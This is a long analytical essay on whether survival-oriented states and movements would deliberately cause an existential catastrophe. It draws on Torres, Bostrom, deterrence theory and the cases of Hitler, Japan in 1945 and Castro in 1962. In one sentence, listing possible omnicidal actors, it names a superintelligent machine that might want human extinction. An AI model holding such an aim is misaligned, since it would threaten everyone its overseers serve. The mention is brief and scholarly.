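# Why states and movements that want to survive are unlikely to destroy humanity, and the danger they still pose

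## What an existential catastrophe is, and how actors come into it

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. Philosophers and scientists have studied such events as a distinct subject since about the turn of the century, mostly by looking at possible causes such as nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and asteroids. Fewer researchers have studied who would cause one. Most governments and armed movements want things that are worth having only if they, their people or their cause survive, which is a reason to think they would not destroy the world on purpose. The strength of that reason depends on what counts as destroying the world and what counts as doing it on purpose.

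### Existential and global catastrophes

The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted risks by scope (how many people are harmed) and intensity (how badly each person is harmed). Scope can be personal, local or global. Intensity is endurable if the victims can recover or cope, and terminal if the harm kills or permanently cripples them. For example, a stolen car is a personal, endurable harm, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom defined them as risks that threaten either to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

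The second half of that definition means that people can live through an existential catastrophe. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) distinguishes three forms. The first is extinction. The second is unrecoverable collapse, in which people survive but civilization never recovers. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord pictured an environment so ruined that humanity permanently returns to foraging. The third is unrecoverable dystopia, or permanent bad rule, in which civilization survives in a terrible form that nobody can change. Ord describes "a world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime gains power over the whole globe and holds everyone in extremely narrow lives, with no way out.

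In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) finds problems with defining an existential catastrophe as human extinction. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction can count. The definition must also exclude the case where *Homo sapiens* evolves into another species just as intelligent and just as capable of living well, since nothing terrible would have happened. Even with these repairs, it leaves out outcomes that look about as bad as extinction, such as a permanent totalitarian takeover under which most future people live miserable lives.

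Not everyone accepts the wider meaning. In the U.S. Code (2022), Congress defined "existential risk" as only the potential for human extinction, so a world dictatorship would not count, however long it lasted. Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, object that defining existential risk by lost value ties the whole field to one group's idea of what is valuable. This report uses the wider meaning, and that choice mostly affects how it treats conquest.

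A global catastrophe does grave harm worldwide, but humanity can recover from it. Bostrom's example is a Nazi-style Reich that lasts for a decade. If the same Reich ruled the entire world and never fell, that would be an existential catastrophe. Daily life under the two regimes might be exactly the same. They differ only in how long they last, so people living under one would have trouble telling which it was. Greaves notes that an observer shortly after a totalitarian takeover could not know for certain that it was permanent.

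Bostrom added that calling ten years of Nazi rule "endurable" does not mean it would be acceptable. The peoples such a Reich set out to destroy would not survive it. The distinction between global and existential catastrophe matters here because many actors might start a war that kills hundreds of millions of people, but far fewer would have any use for omnicide, the deliberate killing of all human beings, or for a collapse that never ends. A survival-oriented actor is a state, movement or leader whose aims require the continued existence of itself, its people or its cause. Such an actor has an obvious motive to avoid an existential catastrophe, but it may have no such motive to avoid a global one if it expects to end up better off.

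### A weapon needs somebody to use it

Ord estimates that nature contributes very little of the danger. According to the review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he puts the combined risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars below one in 2,000 per century, and the total risk over the next hundred years at about one in six. The reviewer rightly warns that there is little hard evidence behind these numbers. But even if Ord is wrong by a factor of ten, most of the risk comes from things that people make and do.

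If so, a list of dangerous technologies is only half of an account, a point the philosopher Émile P. Torres made in several papers in 2016. *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) defines a tool as any technology that serves somebody's purposes, and an agent, or actor, as anything that can choose its own actions, whatever it is made of. A tool does no harm alone, because somebody has to engineer the plague or launch the missile. Torres called the combination of the two an "agent-tool coupling" and argued that nobody can estimate the danger by looking only at the tool.

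The argument rests on a thought experiment, presented most clearly in *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. World A contains many kinds of weapons that could each destroy the world, and almost every citizen has access to them. World B contains only one such weapon, and only a quarter of the population has access to it. Given only this information, anyone would rather live in B. Torres then adds that A is populated by peaceniks and B by psychopaths, so B no longer seems the safer choice.

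This shows that counting weapons does not settle how dangerous a world is. A may still be unsafe, because peaceful people make mistakes, though Torres describes a very similar peaceful world as "extremely safe" in *Agential Risks*. Suppose A has ten billion citizens, each with a one-in-a-billion chance per decade of setting off a weapon by mistake. On average, ten weapons will go off every decade, and one is enough to end the world. Torres partly concedes this. *Agential Risks* allows that a mistake might be the most likely way for the peaceful world to end, and the *Bulletin* article adds that moral character does not appear to be connected with avoiding errors. The danger therefore depends on both the motives of the people holding the weapons and how many of them there are.

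### Intended and unintended catastrophe

In *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology*, Torres (2016) calls the two ways an actor can bring about a catastrophe "terror" and "error", and credits the distinction to the astronomer Martin Rees and others. "Terror" is slightly misleading, because it covers any deliberate attempt, whether by a government or a terrorist group. "Intended" and "unintended" are plainer. An intended catastrophe is one the actor wanted, while an unintended one, which can be just as deadly, results from the actor's choices although the actor did not want it.

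The simplest unintended cases are mistakes. A government might respond to a false warning of incoming missiles by firing back, starting a nuclear war that devastates the globe. A well-meaning amateur biologist might accidentally let a lethal pathogen escape. Professionals also make mistakes with pathogens. Torres cites a laboratory of the US Centers for Disease Control that accidentally contaminated a fairly harmless flu sample with a dangerous strain of bird flu.

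Other cases begin with a deliberate attack. A state that fires nuclear missiles to gain power over its region has to guess how many it can use before smoke from burning cities blocks enough sunlight to make crops fail around the world. If it guesses wrong, the catastrophe is unintended, even though the state meant to start the war.

Some cases fall between accident and intent. Torres counts it as error when a doomsday cult spills its pathogen while still preparing to release it, even though the cult did want everyone to die later. For states, the more important case is a risk taken on purpose. Bostrom observes that large nuclear arsenals on hair-trigger alert inevitably carry some risk of accidental war, and that a government can even gain by making its own control systems risky, because an opponent has more to fear from a threat that nobody fully controls. Such a government wants the risk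 of war, or at least accepts it for the sake of something else, without wanting the war itself. If war comes and humanity does not recover, the catastrophe is unintended, but it is hardly an accident like dropping a test tube, because the government chose to run the risk.

This matters because the wish to survive affects what people try to do. It gives the holder of a doomsday weapon a reason not to use it and to be careful with it, but it does not guarantee that anyone will be careful enough. Torres imagines 500 people in a world of ten billion, each with a button that would destroy everything and a 1 percent chance per decade of pushing it by accident. If the accidents are independent, the chance that all 500 get through a decade without one is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 percent. The chance of doom is therefore over 99 percent per decade, even if none of the 500 wants to harm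 anyone.

The 1 percent is an invented figure, and the result is very sensitive to the number of buttons. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom counted nine nuclear-armed states in 2019. With nine holders, the same error rate gives a chance of about 9 percent per decade, or roughly 60 percent over a century. This is not a forecast of nuclear war, since nobody knows the true rate and a nuclear arsenal may not be a doomsday button. But it shows that even a small group of holders who all badly want to live can be dangerous if the arrangement lasts long enough.

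### Where the question came from

Besides its grid of scope and intensity, Bostrom's 2002 paper divides existential disasters into "bangs" (sudden extinction), "crunches" (humanity lives on but can never develop further), "shrieks" (humanity reaches an advanced future, but only a narrow and undesirable version of it) and "whimpers" (an advanced civilization slowly loses everything worth valuing). It doesn't classify actors and mentions them only in passing. A "tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic" might make a doomsday virus, and "suicidal regimes or terrorists" might get hold of tiny self-replicating machines that could eat the biosphere. The paper doesn't discuss whether a tyrant would have the same reasons as a lunatic to release such a virus, though this seems unlikely because a tyrant generally needs people to rule.

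Torres complained about this in February 2016, and the complaint is mostly fair. Bostrom did explain how two evenly matched states with new weapons could each be pressured to strike first, but his explanation describes a situation and would apply to nearly any two states in it. Torres wanted to know which actors would choose catastrophe if they had the means, and proposed a new subfield to find out.

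Torres's lists of who might want human extinction vary a little from paper to paper. Together they include a superintelligent machine, individuals with a grudge against everyone, environmental extremists who think the biosphere would be better off without people, religious groups who believe that only destroying the world can save it, and some negative utilitarians, who hold that the aim of morality is to minimize suffering and might conclude that a world without people is the surest way to do it. *Agential Risks* also lists rogue states, but for a different reason. Torres thought that a state was unlikely to seek extinction but might turn itself into a tyrannical world government and so bring about what that paper calls "stagnation", a survivable but permanent condition of severe deprivation.

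Later work has mostly focused on people who want to destroy civilization or humanity. Bostrom used the term "apocalyptic residual" for actors who would destroy civilization even if they lost a great deal by it. Ćirković replied in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that researchers still gave little attention to what such actors are like. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) returned to the framework and classified dangerous actors by goal instead of motive: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, setting off global violence or an apocalyptic war, or causing extinction. The same chapter discusses Luke Kemp's idea of "Agents of Doom", the actors who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe had happened, whether or not they wanted one.

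The 2016 papers covered ordinary states and militants in only a few paragraphs, because Torres thought their interest in surviving made them unlikely to end the world deliberately. But these actors have the armies, the territory and, in nine cases, the nuclear weapons. Does wanting to survive restrain them, and what does it fail to prevent even when it does? Is world conquest by one state an exception, a catastrophe that an actor could cause on purpose, survive and benefit from?

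## The argument that wanting to survive rules out destroying humanity

Torres first argued in February 2016 that wanting to survive restrains most dangerous actors, and gave three examples. Anders Breivik, the far-right terrorist who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, wanted to stop what he saw as a Muslim takeover of his country. North Korea would presumably like to dominate the world. Al-Qaeda wanted Western forces out of Muslim lands. Torres thought any of them might cause a global catastrophe if they had the weapons. But they all care about "post-conflict group preservation", meaning that they want their group or cause to still exist when the fighting is over. Torres therefore thought they were unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, except by mistake.

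Torres made this argument in a single paragraph. Written out in steps, it has four premises:

1. The actor's aims require that it, its people or its cause survive.
2. An existential catastrophe would defeat those aims.
3. The actor knows this.
4. The actor acts on its aims.

Therefore, the actor will not intentionally cause an existential catastrophe.

This conclusion is stronger than the one in Torres's article, which is only that these actors "aren't likely" to destroy humanity. The weaker version is right, since each premise is at best true of most actors most of the time. Still, the argument assumes little about the actor, which doesn't have to be decent, care about humanity, or even value survival for its own sake. A movement that only wants to rule a territory still has a reason not to destroy humanity, because it needs people to rule.

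### Who would press the button

In *Agential Risks*, published that August, Torres asked who would want human extinction. Torres imagined a future in which everyone on Earth has access to a doomsday button. Anyone who pressed it to end humanity would have to be both suicidal, in the sense of not valuing their own survival after the catastrophe, and omnicidal, meaning that they want every other human being to die. A suicidal person who wishes nobody else harm would not press the button, and neither would someone who hates the whole world but wants to go on living in it.

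Torres thinks the two teenagers behind the 1999 Columbine High School massacre would plausibly have pressed a button that destroyed humanity if they had come to hate everyone as much as they hated their schoolmates. Torres found no notable group that wanted both to die and to kill everyone else. For example, 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult killed themselves in 1997, but they didn't try to kill the rest of humanity.

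According to Torres, suicide bombers and kamikaze pilots are consistent with this argument because they accept their own deaths so that their group can live. A kamikaze pilot flew into an American ship to protect Japan, and a button that killed everyone in Japan would have made his death pointless. Like other states that ask soldiers to die for them, Japan still wanted to survive, and its pilots didn't decide what weapons it built or when it used them.

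But the omnicidal condition seems too strict to cover every deliberate act. An actor could press the button without wanting everyone dead, if doing so achieved another goal that it cared about more than the lives lost. Suppose a government has just lost its cities to a nuclear attack and can fire back with a weapon it knows will kill everyone. It may want revenge on the enemy more than it wants Brazilians to live, even if it has nothing against Brazilians. The four premises handle this case better than the button test because they concern what the actor is trying to achieve and whether it could still achieve it afterwards.

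### Whether states and movements need to survive

Scholars of international relations have long assumed something close to premise 1. Kenneth Waltz founded neorealism, a theory that explains states' behavior by the lack of any authority above them. He compared states to firms in a market, which all share a basic interest in survival, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations*. But this is weak evidence that states do want to survive, because Waltz assumes it to build a theory. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, he treats states as "unitary actors wanting at least to survive" for that purpose. The assumption may help explain why wars keep happening and still be false of the one government that has a doomsday weapon.

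The political scientists John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato go further and present it as a historical fact. In their book *How States Think* (2023), they call a state "goal rational" if survival is its primary aim. According to Gluck's review, *What Makes a State Rational?* (2023), they spend little time on this because most scholars who study rationality already agree that states overwhelmingly meet the standard. Mearsheimer explained in an interview with The American Conservative that a state can't pursue its other goals if it doesn't survive. The only exception he and Rosato find in the historical record is Germany, which fought on at the end of the Second World War when defeat was certain.

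Zachary Yost, who reviewed the book for the Independent Institute, thinks there are many more. Austria in 1938 and the Republic of Texas both joined a larger neighbor with support from their leaders, their public or both, and Czechoslovakia gave in to German threats in 1939. In a passage that The Misesian quotes, Mearsheimer and Rosato answer some cases of this kind by saying that the leaders of the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and post-Cold War Czechoslovakia wanted to keep their countries whole but couldn't. That might also explain Czechoslovakia in 1939, but it doesn't explain Texas, which joined its neighbor willingly.

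Yost is right that states do not always put their own survival first, but his examples barely weaken the survival argument. Texans gave up a government and went on living, presumably in the hope of living better. Dissolving a state for the good of its citizens is very different from killing everyone. Premise 1 mentions the actor's people and its cause, as well as the actor itself, to account for such cases.

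Germany in 1945 is a more worrying case. Yost argues that the Nazi state would have ceased to exist whether it surrendered or fought on and lost, so fighting to the end was consistent with wanting to survive. If he is right, a regime can pursue its own survival while its people die for it, and the wish to survive may not restrain a leader with little left to lose at all.

Constructivists such as Alexander Wendt raise a different challenge. They hold that a state's interests depend on ideas and identities that can change. If so, some future states might not care about surviving. But most of the things a state might want instead, such as glory, racial purity or the triumph of a religion on Earth, also require people, so human extinction would usually still not serve its aims.

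### Which catastrophes would defeat the actor's aims

Premise 2 is strongest for extinction. In the *Bulletin* article, Torres gives the example of the Irish Republican Army, which could hardly have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity. Extinction would also defeat nearly any other political program, because a program is a plan for how people should live.

The exceptions are aims that consist only of getting rid of something. Al-Qaeda wanted Western troops out of Muslim lands, which everyone's death would achieve, but it also wanted Muslims to go on living there under its own version of Islamic law. Negative utilitarians may not need anyone to survive. Before applying premise 2 to a movement that defines itself by its enemies, we have to find out whether it also wants something for its own side.

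The premise is weaker for unrecoverable collapse. Torres argues that a nuclear winter would ruin harvests around the world and make it harder for North Korea's rulers to control large territories. This is plausible, since a modern state needs food, fuel, taxes and reliable soldiers. But an actor with smaller ambitions, such as a warlord content to rule a valley, might survive a collapse. Some people also want civilization to collapse. Torres thinks that Ted Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, would probably have pressed a button that ended industrial society for good. He wanted people to survive but to go "back to the Pleistocene".

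Most of the loss from an unrecoverable collapse falls on people who would have lived centuries later. A ruler who thinks twenty years ahead has little reason to care whether a collapse lasts two hundred years or forever, so if he is willing to accept a global catastrophe, the prospect that it will be permanent may not stop him. The wish to survive protects against collapse mainly because the first few years would be so bad for him.

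Premise 2 fails when the outcome is permanent rule by the actor itself, because a government that conquers the world and holds it forever has survived and got what it wanted. Torres saw this danger in rogue states such as North Korea and in some religious movements. The Islamic State might expand its caliphate across the world, and "dominionists", Christians who want to govern society by biblical law, might gain control of a state powerful enough to do the same.

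The February article mentioned a North Korean conquest only in parentheses, as arguably a "near-existential" catastrophe. By August, Torres was calling it an existential catastrophe.

The argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that actors that want to survive are very unlikely to aim at extinction and mostly unlikely to aim at collapse. Wanting to survive gives them no reason to avoid ruling the world permanently. It may even give an ambitious actor a reason to try, since a state that ruled the world would have no rivals to fear.

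### What the actor has to know

Premise 3 could mean that an actor knows human extinction would defeat its aims, which takes no expertise. It could also mean that the actor knows a particular attack would cause extinction, which is much harder to know and may be impossible before the attack.

Governments are often badly informed about matters far simpler than how smoke from a nuclear war would affect the world's harvests. Gluck criticizes Mearsheimer and Rosato for calling Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine rational, and cites a British minister, James Cleverly, who said that people weren't telling Vladimir Putin what he needed to hear and that Putin didn't listen when they did. A president who misjudges a neighboring army this badly can also misjudge the effects of that smoke.

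But this kind of ignorance does not refute the conclusion, because the argument covers only intended catastrophes. Torres acknowledges this limit in the proviso that terror can turn into error.

The real threat to the conclusion comes from actors who know that a weapon will kill everyone else but wrongly believe that it will spare them. They could set out to kill nearly all of humanity, expecting their cause to benefit. Some religious groups have expected to outlive everyone else, and a ruler who overestimates the protection of his bunker might expect the same. Most governments seem unlikely to make this mistake, because their officials know that their people live above ground and eat food grown outdoors.

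### Whether leaders act on their aims

Torres wrote that the North Korean regime is unlikely to start an all-out nuclear war "insofar as North Korea is a rational actor". The argument therefore depends on how rational governments are, which is an open question.

Mearsheimer and Rosato answer that most states are rational most of the time. They defend ten decisions that other people have called irrational, and they describe four others as exceptions. Gluck finds the case studies too short to prove much. On the American escalation in Vietnam, for example, the book reports that advisers met with President Johnson but gives almost no detail about what they said. Even if Mearsheimer and Rosato are right, a single irrational decision could still destroy humanity.

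The political scientists Pauly and McDermott make a more direct objection in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*. They agree that no rational leader would choose mutual destruction, but argue that a human leader might choose it out of anger, fear or a desire for revenge. Leaders can't control every event in a crisis, but they do choose how to respond, under stress and with incomplete information. Pauly and McDermott describe three ways this can go wrong: a leader might overreact to an accident, lose self-control after a humiliation, or mistake the unauthorized act of an enemy officer for the enemy's policy.

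In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, the economist Daniel Ellsberg (1960) warned that Soviet behavior might be impulsive or erratic, or that subordinates might act without permission. As a partial answer, he suggested that the worse an attack looks compared with waiting, the more likely a government is to stay deterred when circumstances change, and the more care it will take to avoid false alarms and hasty decisions. Extinction is worse than almost any alternative, so even a government that calculates badly should be able to tell that causing it would be a mistake.

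Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a leader who rants about burning the world is irrational or pretending, because a threat to do something ruinous works better if the other side thinks the person making it is crazy. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, lists appearing irrational as one of four techniques for making threats believable, and adds that some people, such as Hitler, really are irrational.

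A leader who launches missiles in a fury usually wants to hurt a particular enemy, and probably isn't thinking about the rest of humanity. If the war then kills everyone, the leader didn't intend that. To cause extinction intentionally, the leader would have to know that everyone will die and go ahead anyway. That could happen, most plausibly in revenge for an attack that has already destroyed whatever the leader was trying to protect. Schram (2025) makes the same exception in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, saying that no state would deliberately launch a strategic nuclear strike on an opponent that can strike back unless its own existence is already under threat.

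### Accepting a risk of catastrophe

Even if all four premises are true, they rule out only deliberate catastrophe. An actor that would never choose a certain catastrophe may still risk one, just as people who want to live still drive cars.

The economist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear rivals to two mountaineers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other off, because both would fall. But either can step closer to the edge or dance on the loose gravel until the other gives in. Powell (2003) develops this idea formally in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*. Two states that can destroy each other cannot credibly threaten to do so on purpose, but they can credibly threaten to let a crisis continue while the risk of losing control grows.

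How much risk would a survival-oriented actor accept? Suppose it can either stay as it is or gamble on something better, for example by starting a war. Let S be what the status quo is worth to it and W what victory is worth, and let catastrophe be worth 0. Let p be the chance that the gamble ends in catastrophe, and suppose that it otherwise ends in victory. On average, the gamble is worth

(1 − p) × W + p × 0 = (1 − p)W.

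The actor prefers to gamble when this is more than S. Dividing both sides of (1 − p)W > S by W and rearranging gives

p < 1 − S/W.

A very secure actor might value the status quo at 0.95, victory at 1 and catastrophe at 0. The threshold is then 1 − 0.95, or 5 percent. If the chance of catastrophe is 4 percent, the gamble is worth 0.96, so the actor takes it. If the chance is 6 percent, the gamble is worth 0.94, so the actor declines. This actor already has almost everything it wants and would lose all of it in a catastrophe, yet it will accept a risk of nearly one in twenty for a modest improvement.

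The example doesn't show that contented governments really run 5 percent risks, because its numbers are utilities, which economists define by the gambles an actor would accept. Valuing the status quo at 0.95 means being indifferent between keeping it and taking a gamble with a 95 percent chance of victory and a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. A government that would accept no more than a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe has an S of 0.999999.

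In the formula, the threshold is above zero whenever victory is worth more than the status quo. The wish to survive limits the risk an actor will take, possibly to a very low level. It eliminates the risk only if the actor has nothing to gain, or if it will not give up any chance of survival for anything else.

Ellsberg worked with thresholds of this kind in the late 1950s and called them "critical risks". Casselman, in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, explains the idea with one of Ellsberg's own examples, a New York bank teller who faced a woman with a glass of what she said was acid. Suppose that handing over the money costs the teller 20 points, that getting acid in the face costs 100, and that refusing costs nothing if she is bluffing. He should refuse only if the chance that she will throw the acid is below 20 out of 100, or one in five. The formula gives the same answer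 if a successful refusal is worth 100, paying is worth 80 and the acid is worth 0, since 1 − 80/100 is also one in five. (The real teller paid $3,420.)

Powell uses "resolve" for the largest risk of a nuclear strike that a state would run to prevail. If w is the gain from prevailing, s the loss from backing down and d the loss from disaster, resolve is (w + s)/(w + d). This is the same threshold as 1 − S/W. Setting the value of disaster at 0 means adding d to every outcome, which makes victory worth W = w + d and backing down worth S = d − s. Powell's version shows that S is the value of whatever happens if the actor declines to gamble. In a crisis this may be a humiliating retreat, which is worth less than the peace that came before, so even a secure state may accept more risk once somebody has challenged it.

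Leaders have accepted such risks. Powell cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who concluded that American officials in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 believed a nuclear war could start without either side deciding to start one. Although they wanted their country to survive, they accepted some risk of such a war and deliberately used that risk to put pressure on the Soviet Union.

### What the formula leaves out

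The most important omission is ordinary defeat. Most failed wars end in a lost province or a fallen government, and the end of the world is not the main thing that deters people from starting them. Suppose the secure actor's gamble also has a 10 percent chance of a defeat worth 0.4. The gamble is now worth (0.9 − p) × 1 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.94 − p. This is less than 0.95 even if the chance of catastrophe is zero, so the actor won't gamble. The risk of ordinary defeat may therefore be enough to keep a secure state with a lot to lose peaceful.

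The formula also assumes that an actor that avoids catastrophe is sure to win. In a real crisis, holding out longer only makes the other side more likely to give in first. In Powell's example, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 percent or less, and a state whose own resolve is 10 percent runs a risk of only about 1.5 percent. The threshold is therefore a ceiling, and sensible actors will usually stay well below it. But crises can recur, and if each carried an independent 1.5 percent risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would reach about half after 46 of them.

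States can also change the chance of catastrophe. Schram argues that a longer conventional war gives more opportunities for an accident or a misunderstanding to turn it nuclear, so a state that fears escalation may use overwhelming force to finish quickly. He suggests this helps explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so harshly. In such cases, the wish to survive makes a state more aggressive while lowering the risk to the world.

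No one knows the true value of p, so the actor compares its own estimate with the threshold. A government that badly wants a war may find reasons to think the war is safe. If the secure actor believes the risk is 2 percent when it is really 20 percent, it will gamble even though the gamble is terrible by its own standards.

The 0 in the formula is the value the actor places on catastrophe. A government that cares only about itself loses everything if its own country is destroyed, and nothing more if the rest of humanity dies too. It will therefore accept as high a risk of human extinction as of its own country's destruction. If the secure actor takes its 5 percent gamble with a weapon that could kill everyone, about eight billion people share the risk, and most of them would gain nothing if it won.

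## Whose survival is at stake: the leader, the regime, the nation or the cause

A government that wants to survive may want any of four things. It may want its leader to stay alive and, usually, free and in office. It may want the regime to last, with the same institutions and circle of people ruling, perhaps under a new leader. It may want its population to live, whoever rules it, or it may want its cause to have followers somewhere. Human extinction would end all four, so the distinction between them usually doesn't matter to the survival argument. But in a losing war, a leader may be able to save one only by giving up another.

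A leader who cares only about his own life has a reason to avoid any war that might reach him, but not one that kills other people while he sits in a bunker. He may also refuse to surrender to an enemy who will hang him. A leader who cares about the regime is somewhat safer for everyone else, because a regime needs taxpayers, soldiers and public order. But a regime can lose millions of people and still rule the rest. It can also save itself by removing its leader.

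A government that cares about its population has the strongest reason to stop a losing war, since most people survive a surrender. But it might still kill large numbers of foreigners to protect its own citizens.

People who want a cause to survive are harder to predict. A party that wants to govern a country needs people to govern, but its members may decide they can die for the cause if it has followers elsewhere. Believers in some causes, such as national honor, may even think that nobody has to survive for the cause to be served.

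Each of these motives restrains an actor only while there seems to be something left to save.

### Hitler's demolition order

On 18 March 1945, with American troops already across the Rhine, Hitler's armaments minister, Albert Speer, wrote to him that the German economy would collapse within four to eight weeks, and asked him to preserve at least a primitive basis of life for the population. The next day Hitler ordered the destruction of all transport, communications, industry and supplies inside the Reich that the enemy might use. The text of the order, in German History in Documents and Images' *Hitler’s “Scorched Earth” Decree (Nero Decree)*, gives only military reasons. But in a letter to Hitler of 29 March, printed with it, Speer wrote that Hitler had told him in private on the evening of the 18th that if the war was lost, the nation was lost too. Hitler had also said, according to the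 letter, that there was no need to leave people the means for even a primitive existence, because the good ones had already died.

Speer summarized the orders that followed when he testified at his trial in June 1946 (Harvard Law School Library, *Transcript for IMT*). Party officials were to destroy waterworks, gasworks and all stores of food and clothing. Martin Bormann, the head of the party's administration, ordered people in the east and west of the country to move to its center. Millions would have had to walk there with no arrangements to feed them, and Speer expected an unimaginable famine.

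Hitler had not always thought this way. Speer reminded him in a letter that he had once said a government must save the nation from a "heroic end" if it lost a war. He may well have meant it at the time. If so, a leader's concern for his people can be sincere while he is winning and disappear once he has lost, which makes it hard to rely on.

Hitler also told Speer that the future belonged to the stronger nation in the east, so he was not trying to end humanity. It is less clear what he still cared about. In a sworn statement from 1977 in *The Nuremberg Trials*, Speer said that the German people had ultimately meant nothing to Hitler and that hatred of the Jews had driven him. According to Speer, Hitler used the last sentence of his testament to bind Germans to that hatred even after their downfall. Such a cause could outlive the regime, but it still needed some Germans to survive.

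Speer and others obstructed the orders. Speer had already stopped the production of industrial explosives in February. In the Ruhr he had stocks of explosives dropped down mine shafts, and he supplied the most important plants with machine pistols to resist demolition. An official in Bormann's own office held up evacuation orders. On 29 March Hitler gave Speer 24 hours to say that the war was not lost. Speer promised his loyalty instead, regained control of the demolitions, and immediately used it to reissue his own orders protecting industry. In early April he had six more orders sent out in a general's name to protect railway lines, although he had no authority to give them.

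Even so, troops went on blowing up bridges across Germany, Austria and Poland. Hitler had eight officers shot for failing in their duty over the demolition of one bridge, and announced it in the armed forces bulletin as a warning. The men around Hitler never went to him together to ask him to end the war. When Speer recorded a radio speech on 21 April with instructions for the final phase, the recording staff insisted that it be broadcast only after Hitler's death, which would release them from their oath to him.

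Most of these details come from Speer, who was on trial for his life and had strong reason to present himself as the man who saved German industry. Schwendemann (2003), in *Drastic Measures to Defend the Reich at the Oder and the Rhine*, drew attention to a second memorandum, written on 18 March, in which Speer urged a drastic defense of the two rivers. The National WWII Museum's *Sealing the Third Reich's Downfall* warns against making him a hero, because he served Hitler for years and exploited slave labor on a huge scale.

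But officials almost certainly left much of the order undone. The historian Ian Kershaw, whom the museum quotes, calls this the first obvious sign that Hitler's authority was waning. This is only partly reassuring, because Speer could disobey only once the regime was already collapsing. If Hitler had given the same order in 1941, Speer probably would not have tried to disobey it, or would have been killed for trying.

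### National death and surrender in Japan

Japanese leaders talked about national death more openly. *Operations Downfall and Ketsugo* (Cox, 2021) quotes a slogan from the summer of 1945, "One hundred million die proudly". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Admiral Takijiro Onishi said that victory was certain if Japan was prepared to sacrifice 20 million lives in suicide attacks. That was more than a quarter of Japan's population at the time.

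The leaders wanted to save the *kokutai* (usually translated as "national polity"), a vague concept centered on the emperor. Hasegawa, in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*, argues that all of them, from the emperor down, were prepared to sacrifice millions more Japanese for it. This is a clear case of putting a regime's survival above the population's.

Some of the talk was bargaining. According to HistoryNet, the army minister, Korechika Anami, had no hope of winning the war and wanted to hurt the Americans enough to get a negotiated surrender. The diary of Torashiro Kawabe, the army's deputy chief of staff, is harder to explain as a bluff, since he could hardly have been writing it to impress the Americans. On the evening of 9 August, after two atomic bombs and a Soviet invasion of Manchuria, he wrote that Japan should fight on, determined that its entire people would perish, and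 that this would keep the pride of their race forever.

Kawabe's resolve lasted only until 10 August, when the emperor decided at a conference to surrender. "Alas, everything is over," Kawabe wrote. He admitted that he had never been able to promise victory but had not wanted to say the word surrender.

According to American Heritage, seven people had final authority over whether Japan surrendered, the emperor and an inner cabinet of six. The six had to agree, so the military members could block a surrender. On 9 August, according to History News Network, three of the six wanted to surrender on the single condition that Japan keep its imperial system. Anami and the two chiefs of staff opposed this, and the emperor broke the deadlock.

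Historians still argue about whether the atomic bombs or the Soviet attack did more to change his mind. Hasegawa thinks it was the Soviet attack, and Sadao Asada thinks it was the bombs. Herbert Bix, as summarized by the National Security Archive, suggests that the two together made the emperor and his court fear that fighting on would destroy the imperial house. The navy minister, Mitsumasa Yonai, called both events "God's gifts". According to the Taipei Times (2005), they gave the government an excuse to surrender when hostility to the emperor and his government was growing quickly.

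The leaders' concern for the regime first prolonged the war and then helped to end it. In July, Japan's ambassador in Moscow, Naotake Sato, pointed out that it was "meaningless to prove one's devotion by wrecking the State". His foreign minister rejected the advice. The government acted on it only three weeks later, after well over 100,000 more people had died.

### Castro's letter to Khrushchev

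In October 1962 Fidel Castro thought his country was about to be destroyed whatever he did. The United States had discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and its forces were preparing to attack. Castro spent the night of 26–27 October with the Soviet ambassador, Aleksandr Alekseev, drafting a letter to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In *Fidel Castro's Letter*, he wrote that he expected an attack within 24 to 72 hours, most likely from the air. If the Americans invaded to occupy the island, he wrote, that would be the moment "to eliminate this danger forever".

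Alekseev found Castro's phrasing intricate and asked whether he meant that the Soviet Union should strike first with nuclear weapons. According to *Ciphered Telegram from Ambassador to Cuba Alekseev to the Central Committee* (Alekseev, 1962), Castro replied that he did not want to say so directly, but that if the Americans attacked Cuba, the Soviets should act first and wipe them off the face of the earth. Castro put the chance that no attack would come at 5 percent.

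Castro later complained that Khrushchev had misunderstood him. According to *Cable from Soviet Ambassador to Cuba Alekseev to USSR Foreign Ministry* (1962), Castro said he had proposed a strike only in case of an invasion, when Soviet soldiers would be dying alongside Cubans. This is a fair reading of the letter, but the proposal was still not much less dangerous, since he thought an attack of some kind was 95 percent certain.

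In *Dark Beyond Darkness*, Blight and Lang (2018) recall first wondering whether Castro had been suicidal. They thought it unlikely, because he had by then ruled Cuba for 32 years despite American hostility. They found another explanation at a 1992 conference in Havana, where he said that everyone in Cuba had been resigned to disappearing. Blight and Lang call his request for a strike rational given that belief, because he thought he was choosing between a meaningless slaughter and a martyrdom that would take the United States down too. The belief explains why Cuba's survival no longer held him back. He could still serve the cause, and he presented the strike as a way to protect the Soviet Union, where socialism would presumably live on.

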